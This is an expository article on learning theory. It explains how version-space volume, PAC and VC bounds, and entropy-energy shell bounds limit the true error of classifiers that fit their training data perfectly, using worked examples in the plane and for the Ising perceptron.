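# Version-space volume arguments for the generalisation error of classifiers that fit the training data perfectly

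## What does it mean for many classifiers to fit the data perfectly?

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to every possible input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email. A learning algorithm picks one rule from a large class of candidates using a limited number of labelled examples. If the class is rich, many candidates reproduce every training label. These candidates can still disagree almost anywhere else, so some of them may do badly on new inputs. Version-space volume arguments are results in statistical learning theory that place limits on how many of these candidates are bad, or on how bad a typical one is. The limits depend on the share of the whole class that fits the examples and on how accuracy varies across the class.

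The idea of tracking the whole set is older than deep learning. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, described a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy by keeping every rule consistent with the examples so far and eliminating those that conflicted with a new one. Around 1990, physicists and computer scientists began to measure how large the set is. Interest has returned because modern neural networks usually have far more adjustable parameters (weights) than they need to fit their training data, yet mostly do well on new data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, examine one proposed explanation, that among the weight settings with zero training error, those that do well on new data take up much more room. The more common explanation is that the training method steers towards good solutions. Comparing the two requires a precise definition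 of "room".

### Training error and true error

Inputs follow a fixed probability distribution, and a target classifier, the *teacher*, assigns each input its correct label, +1 or −1. A *training set* $S$ consists of $n$ inputs drawn independently from this distribution, with the teacher's labels. A *hypothesis* $h$ is a classifier in the class $H$ from which the learner chooses. Its *training error* is the fraction of the $n$ training examples that it misclassifies. Its *true error* $e(h)$ is the probability that it misclassifies a new input from the same distribution. The learner can compute the training error, but the goal is a low true error.

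A hypothesis with zero training error is a *perfect fit*, also called a "consistent hypothesis" or an "interpolator". A perfect fit alone is weak evidence of low true error. Martinetz and Martinetz (2022), in *Do Highly Over-Parameterized Neural Networks Generalize Since Bad Solutions Are Rare?*, give the extreme case, in which coin tosses decide the labels and there is no teacher. Every hypothesis then has true error exactly 1/2, including every perfect fit, so no way of choosing among the perfect fits helps.

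We therefore need an assumption that connects the hypothesis class $H$ to the labels. The simplest is that some hypothesis in $H$ has true error zero, which is called the *realisable case*. That hypothesis fits every training set, so a perfect fit always exists. But zero training error does not establish that the problem is realisable, because a large network can also fit noisy labels perfectly.

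### The survival probability

Take a hypothesis with true error $e$, and fix it before drawing the training set. It classifies one example correctly with probability $1-e$. The examples are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

$$\Pr_S[\,h \text{ fits all } n \text{ examples}\,] = (1-e)^n .$$

Every volume argument depends on this line. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues derive a theory of learning curves from it in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*. A hypothesis with true error 0.1 survives 10 examples about 35% of the time and 50 examples about 0.5% of the time. One with true error 0.01 survives 50 examples about 61% of the time. Roughly, $n$ examples remove hypotheses whose error is well above $1/n$ and leave the rest. At $e = 1/n$, the survival probability is about 37%.

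The formula applies only to a hypothesis fixed before the training set is drawn. A learner that always outputs a perfect fit chooses its hypothesis because it fits, so that hypothesis fits with probability one, whatever its true error. One can instead apply the formula to every hypothesis in the class, then either add up the survival probabilities of the poor ones (the union bound) or average over the class. Similar hypotheses do not survive independently, because they usually misclassify the same inputs. This dependence does not affect the averages, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values however the terms are related.

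### Volume and the Gibbs learner

The *version space* is the set of all perfect fits in $H$ for a given training set $S$. Its *volume* $V(S)$ is its probability under a *prior* $P$, a probability measure on $H$ that is fixed before the data arrive. For a finite class with a uniform prior, $V(S)$ is the fraction of hypotheses that fit.

These definitions follow Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994), *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory*. In that paper, the prior represents the learner's beliefs, and in much of the analysis the teacher is also drawn at random from it. Neither assumption is necessary here, because the teacher is fixed and the prior only measures the size of sets of classifiers.

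Call a hypothesis *bad* if its true error is at least $\varepsilon$, a threshold chosen in advance. The *density over error* $D(E)$ describes how the prior mass is distributed over values of true error: $D(E)\,dE$ is the mass of hypotheses whose error lies between $E$ and $E+dE$. Averaging the survival probability over the prior gives the mean volume over training sets,

$$\langle V(S)\rangle_S = \int_0^1 (1-E)^n D(E)\,dE .$$

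A learner that requires only a perfect fit can output a random hypothesis drawn from the prior restricted to the version space. This is the *Gibbs learner*. *Guess and check* does the same thing by drawing hypotheses from the prior until one fits. Chiang et al. (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, used it to train neural networks without gradients, by generating random parameter vectors until one classified the whole training set correctly.

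Guess and check has the same probability as the Gibbs learner of choosing from any collection $A$ of perfect fits. It ends in $A$ at guess number $t$ if the first $t-1$ guesses fail, which has probability $(1-V(S))^{t-1}$, and the next one lands in $A$, which has probability $P(A)$. Summing over $t$ gives $P(A)/V(S)$, which is the Gibbs learner's probability of choosing from $A$. The average number of guesses is $1/V(S)$, so the procedure is impractical when the volume is tiny. Pakman and colleagues note that it takes too much computation to use on anything but very small training sets.

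### A running example in the plane

Let the inputs be points in the plane whose directions are spread evenly around the circle. A hypothesis is a straight line through the origin plus a choice of which side gets the label +1. We represent it by an arrow perpendicular to the line, pointing into the side labelled +1. The teacher is one such hypothesis, and $h_\varphi$ is the hypothesis whose arrow makes a signed angle $\varphi$ with the teacher's, where $\varphi$ lies between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. The prior is uniform in $\varphi$.

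Turning a line by an angle $|\varphi|$ sweeps out two opposite wedges, each of angle $|\varphi|$, and the turned line disagrees with the original exactly there. The wedges make up $2|\varphi|$ out of $2\pi$, so

$$e(h_\varphi) = |\varphi|/\pi .$$

The error ranges from 0 for the teacher to 1 for the hypothesis that reverses every label. Since $\varphi$ is uniform, so is the error, and its density is $D(E)=1$ on $[0,1]$. For example, a tenth of the prior has error below 0.1. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) states that the formula "angle over π" holds in any number of dimensions if the inputs have uniform directions. The density does not stay uniform, however. In high dimensions almost all arrows are nearly perpendicular to the teacher's, so the density concentrates around 1/2.

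To find the version space, we reflect each input labelled −1 through the origin and relabel it +1. This doesn't affect which lines through the origin fit the data. All the inputs then lie on the teacher's positive side, with their directions spread evenly. The teacher's line reaches a given input after turning anticlockwise by an angle $u\pi$ or clockwise by $(1-u)\pi$, where $u$ is uniform on $[0,1]$. A single example therefore leaves hypotheses with error up to $u$ anticlockwise from the teacher and up to $1-u$ clockwise, which is always exactly half the class.

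With $n$ examples, only the nearest obstacle on each side counts. Kontorovich and Larsen (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces*, use the same geometry: on each side of the teacher the disagreement wedges are nested, so an example that rules out one line rules out every line further round on that side. The version space is an interval that reaches error $a = \min_i u_i$ one way and $b = \min_i (1-u_i)$ the other. The full circle has length 2 in these units (error 1 each way), hence

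$$V(S) = \frac{a+b}{2}.$$

The smallest of $n$ independent uniform numbers has mean $1/(n+1)$. This applies to $a$ and to $b$, so the mean volume is $1/(n+1)$ as well. The general formula gives the same answer, since $\int_0^1 (1-E)^n\,dE = 1/(n+1)$.

The volume varies somewhat between training sets, which its average doesn't show. Without this variation, guess and check would need $n+1$ guesses on average. The actual average, found by averaging $2/(a+b)$ over training sets, is $2n$, because occasional sets with an unusually small version space take very many guesses.

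In this example, only the angle $\varphi = 0$ has true error zero, so the set of flawless hypotheses has prior probability zero, even though the problem is realisable. In *Rethinking generalization of classifiers in separable classes scenarios and over-parameterized regimes*, Martinetz, Linse and Martinetz (2024) ran a similar planar experiment but left two narrow sectors of the plane without data. A range of lines therefore makes no mistakes, and the flawless set has positive volume.

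### Three questions about the perfect fits

Suppose four training examples have $u$ equal to 0.3, 0.45, 0.7 and 0.9. Then $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, so the line can turn 54° one way and 18° the other without misclassifying any of them. The volume is 0.2, which happens to be the average for $n=4$. We set the threshold for a bad hypothesis at $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

Some bad perfect fits remain, since the worst has error just under 0.3. They make up 25% of the perfect fits, because the interval has length 0.4 and the part with error above 0.2 has length 0.1. The average error of a perfect fit for an interval of this kind is $(a^2+b^2)/(2(a+b))$, which here is 0.125. This is the average error of a Gibbs learner, and it is less than half the worst error.

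Much of the disagreement over whether theory can explain generalisation comes from confusing these questions. Textbook analysis is about whether any bad hypothesis remains in the version space. Lecture slides such as UW-Madison's *Introduction to Learning Theory Part 2* call a version space "ε-exhausted" when every hypothesis in it has true error below $\varepsilon$, and then bound the probability that this fails. Martinetz and colleagues point out that such a bound ignores how many bad hypotheses there are, because it is meant to exclude all of them. They instead allow some to remain and bound their share of the version space, which requires far less data.

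If no bad perfect fit remains, the bad share is zero and the average error is below $\varepsilon$. However, a low average error can coexist with a sizeable bad share. By Markov's inequality, the bad share is at most the average error divided by $\varepsilon$, which gives a bound of 62.5% in the example, where the actual share is 25%. The bad shares at all thresholds together determine the average error, which is the integral of the bad share over $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1.

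On real data, classifiers that fit the training set perfectly can differ greatly in test accuracy. In *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime*, Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney (2020) studied linear classifiers on images of handwritten zeros and ones, with 784 pixels per image, and sampled 10,000 perfect fits at random from the version space. With 350 training examples, nearly all of the sampled classifiers were at least 95% accurate on test images. To find bad classifiers, they added training points built from sign-flipped copies of the real ones and trained by gradient descent to fit all the points. The resulting classifiers still classified the 350 real examples perfectly but got almost every test image wrong.

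A guarantee that no bad perfect fit remains covers any algorithm that fits the data, even one that seeks out bad fits. By contrast, the bad share and the average error describe the Gibbs learner, and they carry over to another learner only if it picks from the version space in roughly the same way. In the experiment above, gradient descent trained on 350 genuine points and 433 planted ones did not pick this way. Martinetz and colleagues assume that an algorithm about which nothing further is known chooses every perfect fit with equal probability. This assumption is a reasonable starting point, but no theorem establishes it.

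All three answers also depend on which training set is drawn. Results therefore either average over training sets or hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw. The *confidence parameter* $\delta$ is an upper bound on the probability that the guarantee fails.

### Volume depends on the measure

The volume of the version space is defined only relative to a prior, and calling the prior "uniform" does not fully specify it. For example, a toy model with two parameters $p$ and $q$ outputs $pqx$ for an input $x$, where the parameters, inputs and labels are all 0 or 1. Three of the four parameter settings give the function that always outputs 0, and one gives the function that copies its input. If the only training example is $x=1$ with label 0, only the constant function fits. Its volume is 3/4 if the prior is uniform over parameters and 1/2 if it is uniform over functions. Large networks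 have the same kind of redundancy on a much larger scale, with many parameter settings giving the same function.

For continuous parameters, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, remark that a truly uniform prior does not exist on an infinite set, and use priors that resemble standard ways of initialising a network, such as Gaussian weights or weights uniform in a box. These priors differ even in the planar example. Gaussian weights of equal variance give arrows with uniform direction, but weights uniform in a square make diagonal directions twice as dense as directions along the axes. With the square prior, the volume of a version space therefore depends on the teacher's direction.

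Theisen and colleagues use the uniform measure on the sphere. They expect their main conclusions to hold under any reasonable alternative, because they take such measures to be absolutely continuous with respect to the uniform one. Absolute continuity guarantees that a set with volume zero under the uniform measure also has volume zero under the alternative, but a set with volume one in a million under one measure can still have volume one half under the other. This matters because claims that bad fits are rare concern sets whose volume is small but not zero.

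Pakman and colleagues object more broadly that volume is "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation, because how well a hypothesis generalises depends on the data it will be applied to and cannot be determined from the training set. Generalisation does depend on that data, through the true error. Computing $V(S)$ requires only the prior and the training set, but splitting that volume into good and bad parts also requires the teacher and the input distribution. The same class under the same prior can have a favourable $D(E)$ for one teacher and a very unfavourable one for another.

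## How many examples rule out every bad classifier?

The strictest requirement on a version space is that it contain no bad hypotheses. For a finite class, a short calculation gives a number of examples that is enough to ensure this with high probability, for any teacher and input distribution.

The calculation became a standard tool in the 1980s. In 1984 Valiant proposed judging a learner by whether it outputs, with high probability, a hypothesis with small true error, a criterion known as "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth showed in *Occam's razor* (1987) that a fast method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with the data is enough for PAC learning. Their argument uses the finite-class bound, which they later credited to both Vapnik's 1982 book and their own paper. In 1988 Haussler restated the problem in terms of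 Mitchell's version spaces, asking how many examples it takes to ε-exhaust one, meaning to remove every bad hypothesis from it.

### The bound for a finite class

Suppose $H$ is finite and the $n$ training examples are independent. Then

$$\Pr_S[\text{a bad perfect fit remains}] \le |H|\,e^{-\varepsilon n}.$$

The proof starts with the set $B$ of bad hypotheses. The teacher, the input distribution and $\varepsilon$ determine $B$ before anyone draws data, so each $h$ in $B$ is a fixed hypothesis and the survival formula applies to it. Because the examples are independent, $h$ fits all $n$ examples with probability $(1-e(h))^n$, which is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

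The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so some member of $B$ survives with probability at most $|B|(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This step assumes nothing about how the survival of one hypothesis relates to that of another. We then replace the unknown $|B|$ by $|H|$, which is where the proof needs $H$ to be finite. Since $1-\varepsilon \le e^{-\varepsilon}$, the probability is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon n}$, which completes the proof.

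The inequality does not require realisability, which only ensures that the version space is not empty. Haussler (1989) points out in *Learning Conjunctive Concepts in Structural Domains* that, without realisability, a learner with enough data will produce either a good hypothesis or no hypothesis at all.

A volume argument gives the same bound. Under a uniform prior, each hypothesis has mass $1/|H|$. The bad hypotheses that survive have expected total mass at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, and if even one survives, their total mass is at least $1/|H|$. By Markov's inequality, the probability that any survives is therefore at most $|H|(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The factor $|H|$ comes from requiring the bad volume to be zero rather than just small.

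### Solving for the number of examples

Setting the bound equal to $\delta$ and solving gives

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

Read the other way, $n$ examples guarantee that every perfect fit has error at most $(\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta))/n$, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

For a class of $2^{20}$ hypotheses, about a million, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, 169 examples are enough, because $\ln|H| = 13.86$ and $\ln(1/\delta) = \ln 20 = 3.00$. Using $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ instead of its upper bound $e^{-\varepsilon n}$ lowers this only to 161. The number of examples grows with the logarithm of the class size, so doubling the class adds about 7 examples.

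The bound can be loose even for small problems. The lecture slides *Computational Learning Theory* apply it to a task with 973 hypotheses about which days suit a certain sport, and calculate that 99 examples are enough for the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The task describes a day by six weather attributes, one with three values and five with two, so there are only 96 different days.

A neural network with a million 16-bit weights has 16 million bits of settings, so it can represent at most $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ different classifiers. The natural logarithm of this number is about $1.1\times10^7$, so at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the bound requires about $1.1\times10^8$ examples, or 111 per weight. The confidence parameter hardly matters, since $\delta = 0.05$ accounts for only 30 of these examples. Even guaranteeing an error below 1/2 takes 16,000,005 examples, one for each bit and five more for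 confidence.

A training set with $n$ binary labels carries at most $n$ bits of label information. A hypothesis that takes more than $n$ bits to write down may just be a copy of the labels. In the lecture notes *Computational Learning Theory*, Kanade says that learning by Occam's razor requires an explanation that is, at the very least, shorter than the data.

### The exact answer in the plane

In the running example we can compute the probability of a bad perfect fit exactly, which shows how much the union bound loses. The version space reaches error $a = \min_i u_i$ on one side of the teacher and $b = \min_i(1-u_i)$ on the other, where the $u_i$ are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$. A bad perfect fit remains if $a$ or $b$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. Each does so with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Both do so when every $u_i$ lies between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$, which has probability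 $(1-2\varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon \le 1/2$, therefore,

$$\Pr_S[\text{a bad perfect fit remains}] = 2(1-\varepsilon)^n - (1-2\varepsilon)^n .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the probability that some bad classifier fits all four examples is 0.69, so the earlier training set, which left some bad classifiers, was typical. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the probability that some bad classifier fits every example first drops below 0.05 at 35 examples.

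The error of the worst perfect fit is the larger of $a$ and $b$. (Strictly it is a limit that perfect fits approach.) Its mean is the integral over $\varepsilon$ of the probability that it exceeds $\varepsilon$:

$$\int_0^1 2(1-\varepsilon)^n\,d\varepsilon - \int_0^{1/2}(1-2\varepsilon)^n\,d\varepsilon = \frac{2}{n+1} - \frac{1}{2(n+1)} = \frac{1.5}{n+1}.$$

Neither result depends on the prior, because reweighting the hypotheses does not change which of them fit the training data. Both results also hold for any continuous distribution of input directions, because we can measure each wedge by its probability instead of its angle, and the $u_i$ are then still uniform.

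If we keep only $2^{20}$ evenly spaced arrows, including the teacher's, the finite-class bound applies and requires 169 examples. But these arrows are a subset of the full circle, so 35 examples must be enough for them too. As the spacing gets finer, the bound grows without limit, while 35 examples remain enough. The bound grows because it adds up the survival probabilities of all the bad arrows, of which there are already hundreds of thousands here. Because the disagreement wedges on each side of the teacher are nested, we only need to rule out the nearest bad arrow on each side.

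Some counting is still necessary, because the hypothesis that the learner outputs depends on the sample. Schapire and Xi (2008), in *COS 511*, give this reason for rejecting a shortcut that leaves out $|H|$. The shortcut applies $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ directly to the output hypothesis and concludes that $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ examples suffice. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it gives 30 examples. In the plane, however, a learner that always picks the worst perfect fit to 30 examples would have error above 0.1 on 8.4% of training sets, which is more than the 5% that $\delta$ allows.

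### Infinite classes

When $H$ is infinite, the bound $|H|e^{-\varepsilon n}$ is infinite too, so it gives no guarantee. One remedy is to identify by hand a few regions that cover the learner's possible errors. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) does this for a learner that has to recover the range of heights and weights that count as "medium build". This range is a rectangle in the plane with sides parallel to the axes, and the learner outputs the smallest such rectangle around the positive examples. Suppose we mark off a strip of probability $\varepsilon/4$ along the inside of each side of the true rectangle. If every strip contains an example, the part of the true rectangle that the output misses has total probability less than $\varepsilon$. With $(4/\varepsilon)\ln(4/\delta)$ examples, this happens with probability at least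 $1-\delta$. The argument works for any distribution, but only for that learner and that shape.

The general remedy is to count labellings instead of hypotheses. The *growth function* $\Pi(m)$ is the largest number of ways $H$ can label $m$ inputs. In the plane, each input cuts the circle of arrows at two opposite points, so $m$ inputs in different directions cut it into $2m$ arcs. All arrows in an arc give the same labels, so $\Pi(m) = 2m$. The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* $d$ is the largest $m$ for which $H$ can produce all $2^m$ labellings of some $m$ inputs. It is 2 for the planar class, since three inputs allow only 6 of the 8 labellings. When $m > d$, the growth function is at most $(em/d)^d$, which is polynomial in $m$.

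In Haussler's 1989 paper the resulting bound on the probability that a bad perfect fit remains is

$$2\,\Pi(2n)\,2^{-\varepsilon n/2}.$$

The proof draws a second, imaginary set of $n$ inputs. A bad hypothesis that fits the first set will usually make at least $\varepsilon n/2$ mistakes on the second. Up to a factor of 2, it is therefore enough to bound the chance that some hypothesis makes no mistakes on the first set and at least $\varepsilon n/2$ on the second. The hypotheses produce at most $\Pi(2n)$ patterns on the $2n$ inputs together. If a pattern contains $k$ mistakes, shuffling the inputs at random puts all $k$ in the second set with probability at most $2^{-k}$. A union bound over these patterns then replaces the earlier union bound over hypotheses.

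From this Blumer and colleagues derive, under a mild technical condition on $H$, a sufficient number of examples:

$$n \ge \max\left(\frac{4}{\varepsilon}\log_2\frac{2}{\delta},\; \frac{8d}{\varepsilon}\log_2\frac{13}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

Shawe-Taylor, Anthony and Biggs (1989), in *Bounding Sample Size with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, let the second set be larger than the first and obtain smaller constants. The results for the planar class with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$ are as follows.

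| Method | Examples |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 35 |
| Finite-class bound, $2^{20}$ directions | 169 |
| VC bound of Shawe-Taylor and colleagues | 294 |
| Growth-function bound | 313 |
| VC bound of Blumer and colleagues | 1,124 |

The bound for an infinite class thus has much larger constants and an extra factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ multiplying $d$. This factor is necessary for some classes but not for others. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) gives the exact condition under which the worst perfect fit has error of order $1/n$ for every distribution, instead of $(\log n)/n$. The condition is that there is a finite limit on how many inputs can be chosen so that some hypothesis has, for each input, a rival in the class that disagrees with it there and on none of the others. In the plane this limit is 2, because only neighbouring arcs differ in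 a single label, so the condition holds, consistent with the rate $1.5/(n+1)$.

For some finite classes, though, the VC bound requires fewer examples than counting classifiers does. Blumer and colleagues consider linear classifiers on $k$ binary inputs. There are at least $2^{k(k-1)/2}$ of these, but the VC dimension of the class is at most $k+1$. With $k = 100$ and the usual $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, counting classifiers requires at least 34,000 examples, and the sharper VC bound about 12,000. The VC bound doesn't help much with the million-weight network. According to Haussler's *Overview of the Probably Approximately Correct (PAC) Learning Framework*, the known upper limits on the VC dimension of multilayer networks are slightly above the number of weights. A dimension of one million gives about $1.2\times10^8$ examples, roughly what counting 16-bit settings gave.

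### When bad perfect fits exist

The exact calculation lowered the figure in the plane, but no proof can do the same for a network that can memorise its training set, because fewer examples would not rule out every bad classifier.

Kanade describes a program that fits any data by listing the training inputs with their labels and outputting 0 for everything else. If it instead outputs the opposite of the teacher's label for everything else, it still makes no training mistakes, but its true error is 1 when no single input has positive probability. A network can do nearly the same. Reversing the sign of the output turns the teacher into its opposite, and a few extra units for each training input can then correct the label in a tiny region around that input. Any class large enough to include the reversed teacher with $n$ such corrections contains a perfect fit with error close to 1 for every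 training set of size $n$. The probability that a bad perfect fit remains is then exactly 1, so no valid upper bound on it can be smaller.

The planar class contains the reversed teacher too, but it has no room for corrections, so a single example removes it.

Being able to fit arbitrary labels on the training inputs is a slightly weaker property than this. A network might fit a few wrong labels by making errors only very close to those inputs, which would barely change its true error. But fitting wrong labels can also cause widespread errors on new inputs. Theisen and colleagues' digit classifiers failed on almost every test image after training with planted points.

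If the guarantee must also hold for every input distribution, the number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension $d$. Suppose $d = 2n$, where $n is the number of training examples, and let the inputs be uniform over $2n$ points that $H$ can label in every possible way. The training set contains at most half of these points. Some classifier in $H$ fits the training set perfectly but is wrong on every other point, so its error is at least 1/2.

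Choosing a better perfect fit does not fully solve this version of the problem. Blumer and colleagues average over all the ways a teacher could label those points. The labels of the unseen points are then like coin tosses, so every learner has average error at least $(d-n)/(2d)$, here 1/4. For any learner, including gradient descent, some teacher in the class therefore produces an average error at least this large. When a network with $d \ge 2n$ does well, the explanation must involve the actual teacher or the actual inputs, as well as which perfect fit the training method picks.

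### The same guarantee for every learner

When the finite-class bound applies, it holds for every input distribution, every teacher and every learner that fits the training data perfectly. It doesn't require a prior or any knowledge of how errors are spread over the class.

This guarantee is useful when the learner is hard to analyse. Haussler's 1989 paper concerns rules about scenes of several objects, such as "a polygon beside a small circle". Deciding whether any such rule fits the data is NP-complete, so practical programs use heuristics that may fail to find one. But if a heuristic does find a rule that fits enough examples, the guarantee applies regardless of how the heuristic found it.

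The class can also be limited to the hypotheses that the learner might output for a given kind of teacher and number of examples. Haussler calls this the *effective* hypothesis space in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* (1986) and applies the bound to it. One of his algorithms learns rules that are lists of conditions. If the true rule has $p$ conditions, the algorithm outputs a rule with at most about $p\ln n + 1$ conditions, even with thousands of attributes to choose from, and the required number of examples grows only logarithmically with the number of attributes. A similar result for a large network would require proving that training on real data reaches only a small part of the class, and that part would have to be specified before seeing the data.

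Because the bound holds for every teacher and distribution, it predicts actual performance poorly. According to Haussler's overview, plotting the guaranteed error against $n$ gives at best the upper envelope of the learning curves for all teachers and distributions. An experiment measures the curve for one teacher and one distribution, which can lie far below that envelope.

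## What is gained by counting the classifiers at each error level?

The finite-class bound assigns every bad hypothesis the same survival probability, $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, as if its error were exactly at the threshold $\varepsilon$. With a threshold of 0.1 and 50 examples, this overstates the survival probability of a hypothesis with error 0.5 by a factor of nearly six trillion, and in many large classes nearly every hypothesis has an error close to 0.5. Haussler and colleagues therefore sort the hypotheses by true error in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* and use the correct survival probability for each.

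Suppose the class is finite and its hypotheses take the error values $\varepsilon_1 < \varepsilon_2 < \dots < \varepsilon_r$. The hypotheses with error $\varepsilon_j$ form a *shell* around the teacher, and $Q_j$ is their number. Let $i$ be the smallest index for which

$$\sum_{j=i}^{r} Q_j\,(1-\varepsilon_j)^n \le \delta .$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every perfect fit has true error below $\varepsilon_i$.

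The proof follows that of the finite-class bound. The index $i$ does not depend on the training set, so by the union bound the probability that any hypothesis in shells $i$ to $r$ fits the training data perfectly is at most the sum above, which is at most $\delta$. Replacing every $\varepsilon_j$ in the sum by $\varepsilon_i$, and the number of hypotheses in these shells by $|H|$, gives the finite-class bound. The shell bound is therefore never weaker.

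The union bound adds up, over all classifiers with error above $\varepsilon$, the probability that each fits all $n$ training examples. This sum is also the average number of such classifiers that fit the training data perfectly. Under a uniform prior, it equals $|H|$ times the average volume of the part of the version space with error above $\varepsilon$. When the errors are closely spaced, the sum is $|H|\int_{\varepsilon}^1 (1-E)^n D(E)\,dE$, where $D(E)$ is the density of classifiers at error $E$. Knowing this density can therefore tighten even a guarantee that covers every perfect fit.

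In the planar example the improvement is modest. With $2^{20}$ evenly spaced arrows the density is uniform, and the sum is very nearly $2^{20}(1-\varepsilon)^{n+1}/(n+1)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it drops below 0.05 at 114 examples, compared with 161 for $|H|(1-\varepsilon)^n$ and 35 for the exact calculation. The remaining gap between the shell sum and the exact calculation comes from the union bound, which the shell sum still uses. Counting by error level helps more when the hypotheses near the teacher are a tiny minority.

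### Entropy against energy

It is hard to see how the shell sum depends on $n$. Haussler and colleagues simplify it by letting the class and the training set grow together, which physicists call the thermodynamic limit. They take a sequence of classes in which the number of parameters $N$ increases, and measure the number of examples in units of a scale $t$ that grows with $N$, so that $n = \alpha t$. Often $t = N$, and $\alpha$ is then the number of examples per parameter.

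Next, find a continuous function $s(\varepsilon)$, the *entropy*, such that $\ln Q_j \le t\,s(\varepsilon_j)$ for every shell once $N$ is large. Each term of the sum then satisfies

$$Q_j(1-\varepsilon_j)^n \le \exp\!\Big(t\,\big[\,s(\varepsilon_j) - \big(-\alpha\ln(1-\varepsilon_j)\big)\big]\Big).$$

The quantity $-\alpha\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ is the *energy*. Entropy measures how many hypotheses have a given error, and energy measures how strongly the examples tend to eliminate them. The bound on the average number of survivors grows exponentially with $t$ where entropy is larger than energy, and shrinks exponentially where it is smaller.

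Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the largest error at which entropy is at least as large as energy, which is the rightmost point where the two curves cross. For any margin $\tau > 0$, energy exceeds entropy by at least a fixed $\mu > 0$ at all errors from $\varepsilon^*+\tau$ upwards. The shells in that range contribute at most $r e^{-\mu t}$ in total, which tends to zero if the number of shells $r$ grows more slowly than any exponential in $t$. So with probability approaching one, every perfect fit has error below $\varepsilon^*+\tau$. Any crossings further left give no upper bound on the error, because hypotheses nearer to $\varepsilon^*$ may still survive.

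As $\alpha$ grows, the energy curve gets steeper and the rightmost crossing moves left, in a way that depends on the shape of the entropy curve. The finite-class bound corresponds to a flat entropy, $s(\varepsilon) = \ln 2$ for a class of $2^N$ hypotheses, and the crossing approaches zero smoothly, at about $0.69/\alpha$. If $s$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^y$ near zero, with $y$ between 0 and 1, setting $s$ equal to $\alpha\varepsilon$ gives an error proportional to $\alpha^{-1/(1-y)}$. For $y = 1/2$, the bound falls as $1/\alpha^2$. If $y$ is greater than 1, energy exceeds entropy at all small errors, so the crossing jumps to zero from some positive value.

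An entropy curve with two humps can produce two sudden drops. A smaller hump between them may have no effect, because the examples needed to eliminate the large hump on its right are enough to eliminate the smaller one too.

### The perceptron with weights of plus or minus one

A perceptron labels an input by the sign of a weighted sum of its coordinates. Let each of the $N$ weights be $+1$ or $-1$, which gives $2^N$ hypotheses, and let the teacher be one of them. Physicists call this the Ising perceptron. If the input distribution is the same in every direction, the error of a hypothesis is its angle to the teacher divided by $\pi$, as in the plane.

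Flipping $j$ of the teacher's weights gives a vector whose cosine with the teacher is $1-2j/N$. All hypotheses with $j$ flips therefore have the same error, and

$$\varepsilon_j = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\!\Big(1-\frac{2j}{N}\Big), \qquad \frac{j}{N} = \sin^2\!\Big(\frac{\pi\varepsilon_j}{2}\Big), \qquad Q_j = \binom{N}{j}.$$

A standard inequality says that $\ln\binom{N}{j}$ is at most $N\,\mathrm{Ent}(j/N)$, where $\mathrm{Ent}(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ is the entropy function. With $t = N$ we can therefore use

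$$s(\varepsilon) = \mathrm{Ent}\big(\sin^2(\pi\varepsilon/2)\big).$$

This curve rises from zero to a peak of $\ln 2$ at error 1/2 and falls back to zero. Near zero it grows like $\varepsilon^2$, up to a logarithmic factor, so the bound must end in a jump. The table below compares the bound's limiting values with those of the finite-class bound.

| Examples per weight | Shell bound on error | Finite-class bound on error |
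|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 1.4 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.37 |

The jump to zero is at 1.448 examples per weight. The last hypotheses to be eliminated are those with an error of about 0.25. They differ from the teacher in about 15% of the weights, and there are roughly $e^{0.4165N}$ of them. Each example removes a quarter of them on average, which lowers the logarithm of their expected number by 0.2877, so reducing that number to about one takes $0.4165/0.2877 \approx 1.448$ examples per weight. Hypotheses closer to the teacher are harder to eliminate individually, but there are so few that they are eliminated sooner.

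For 1,000 weights and $\delta = 0.05$, the shell sum needs about 1,460 examples to rule out every hypothesis except the teacher. The finite-class bound needs about 34,600 because it applies the error of the nearest hypothesis, 0.02, to the whole class. In general, the number of examples needed grows as $N^{3/2}$ for the finite-class bound and as $N$ for the shell sum.

With high probability, no hypothesis with an error below the left-hand crossing survives except the teacher. At 1.4 examples per weight, any other perfect fit must have an error between about 0.19 and 0.32, so the version space contains the teacher and possibly some hypotheses in a ring around it.

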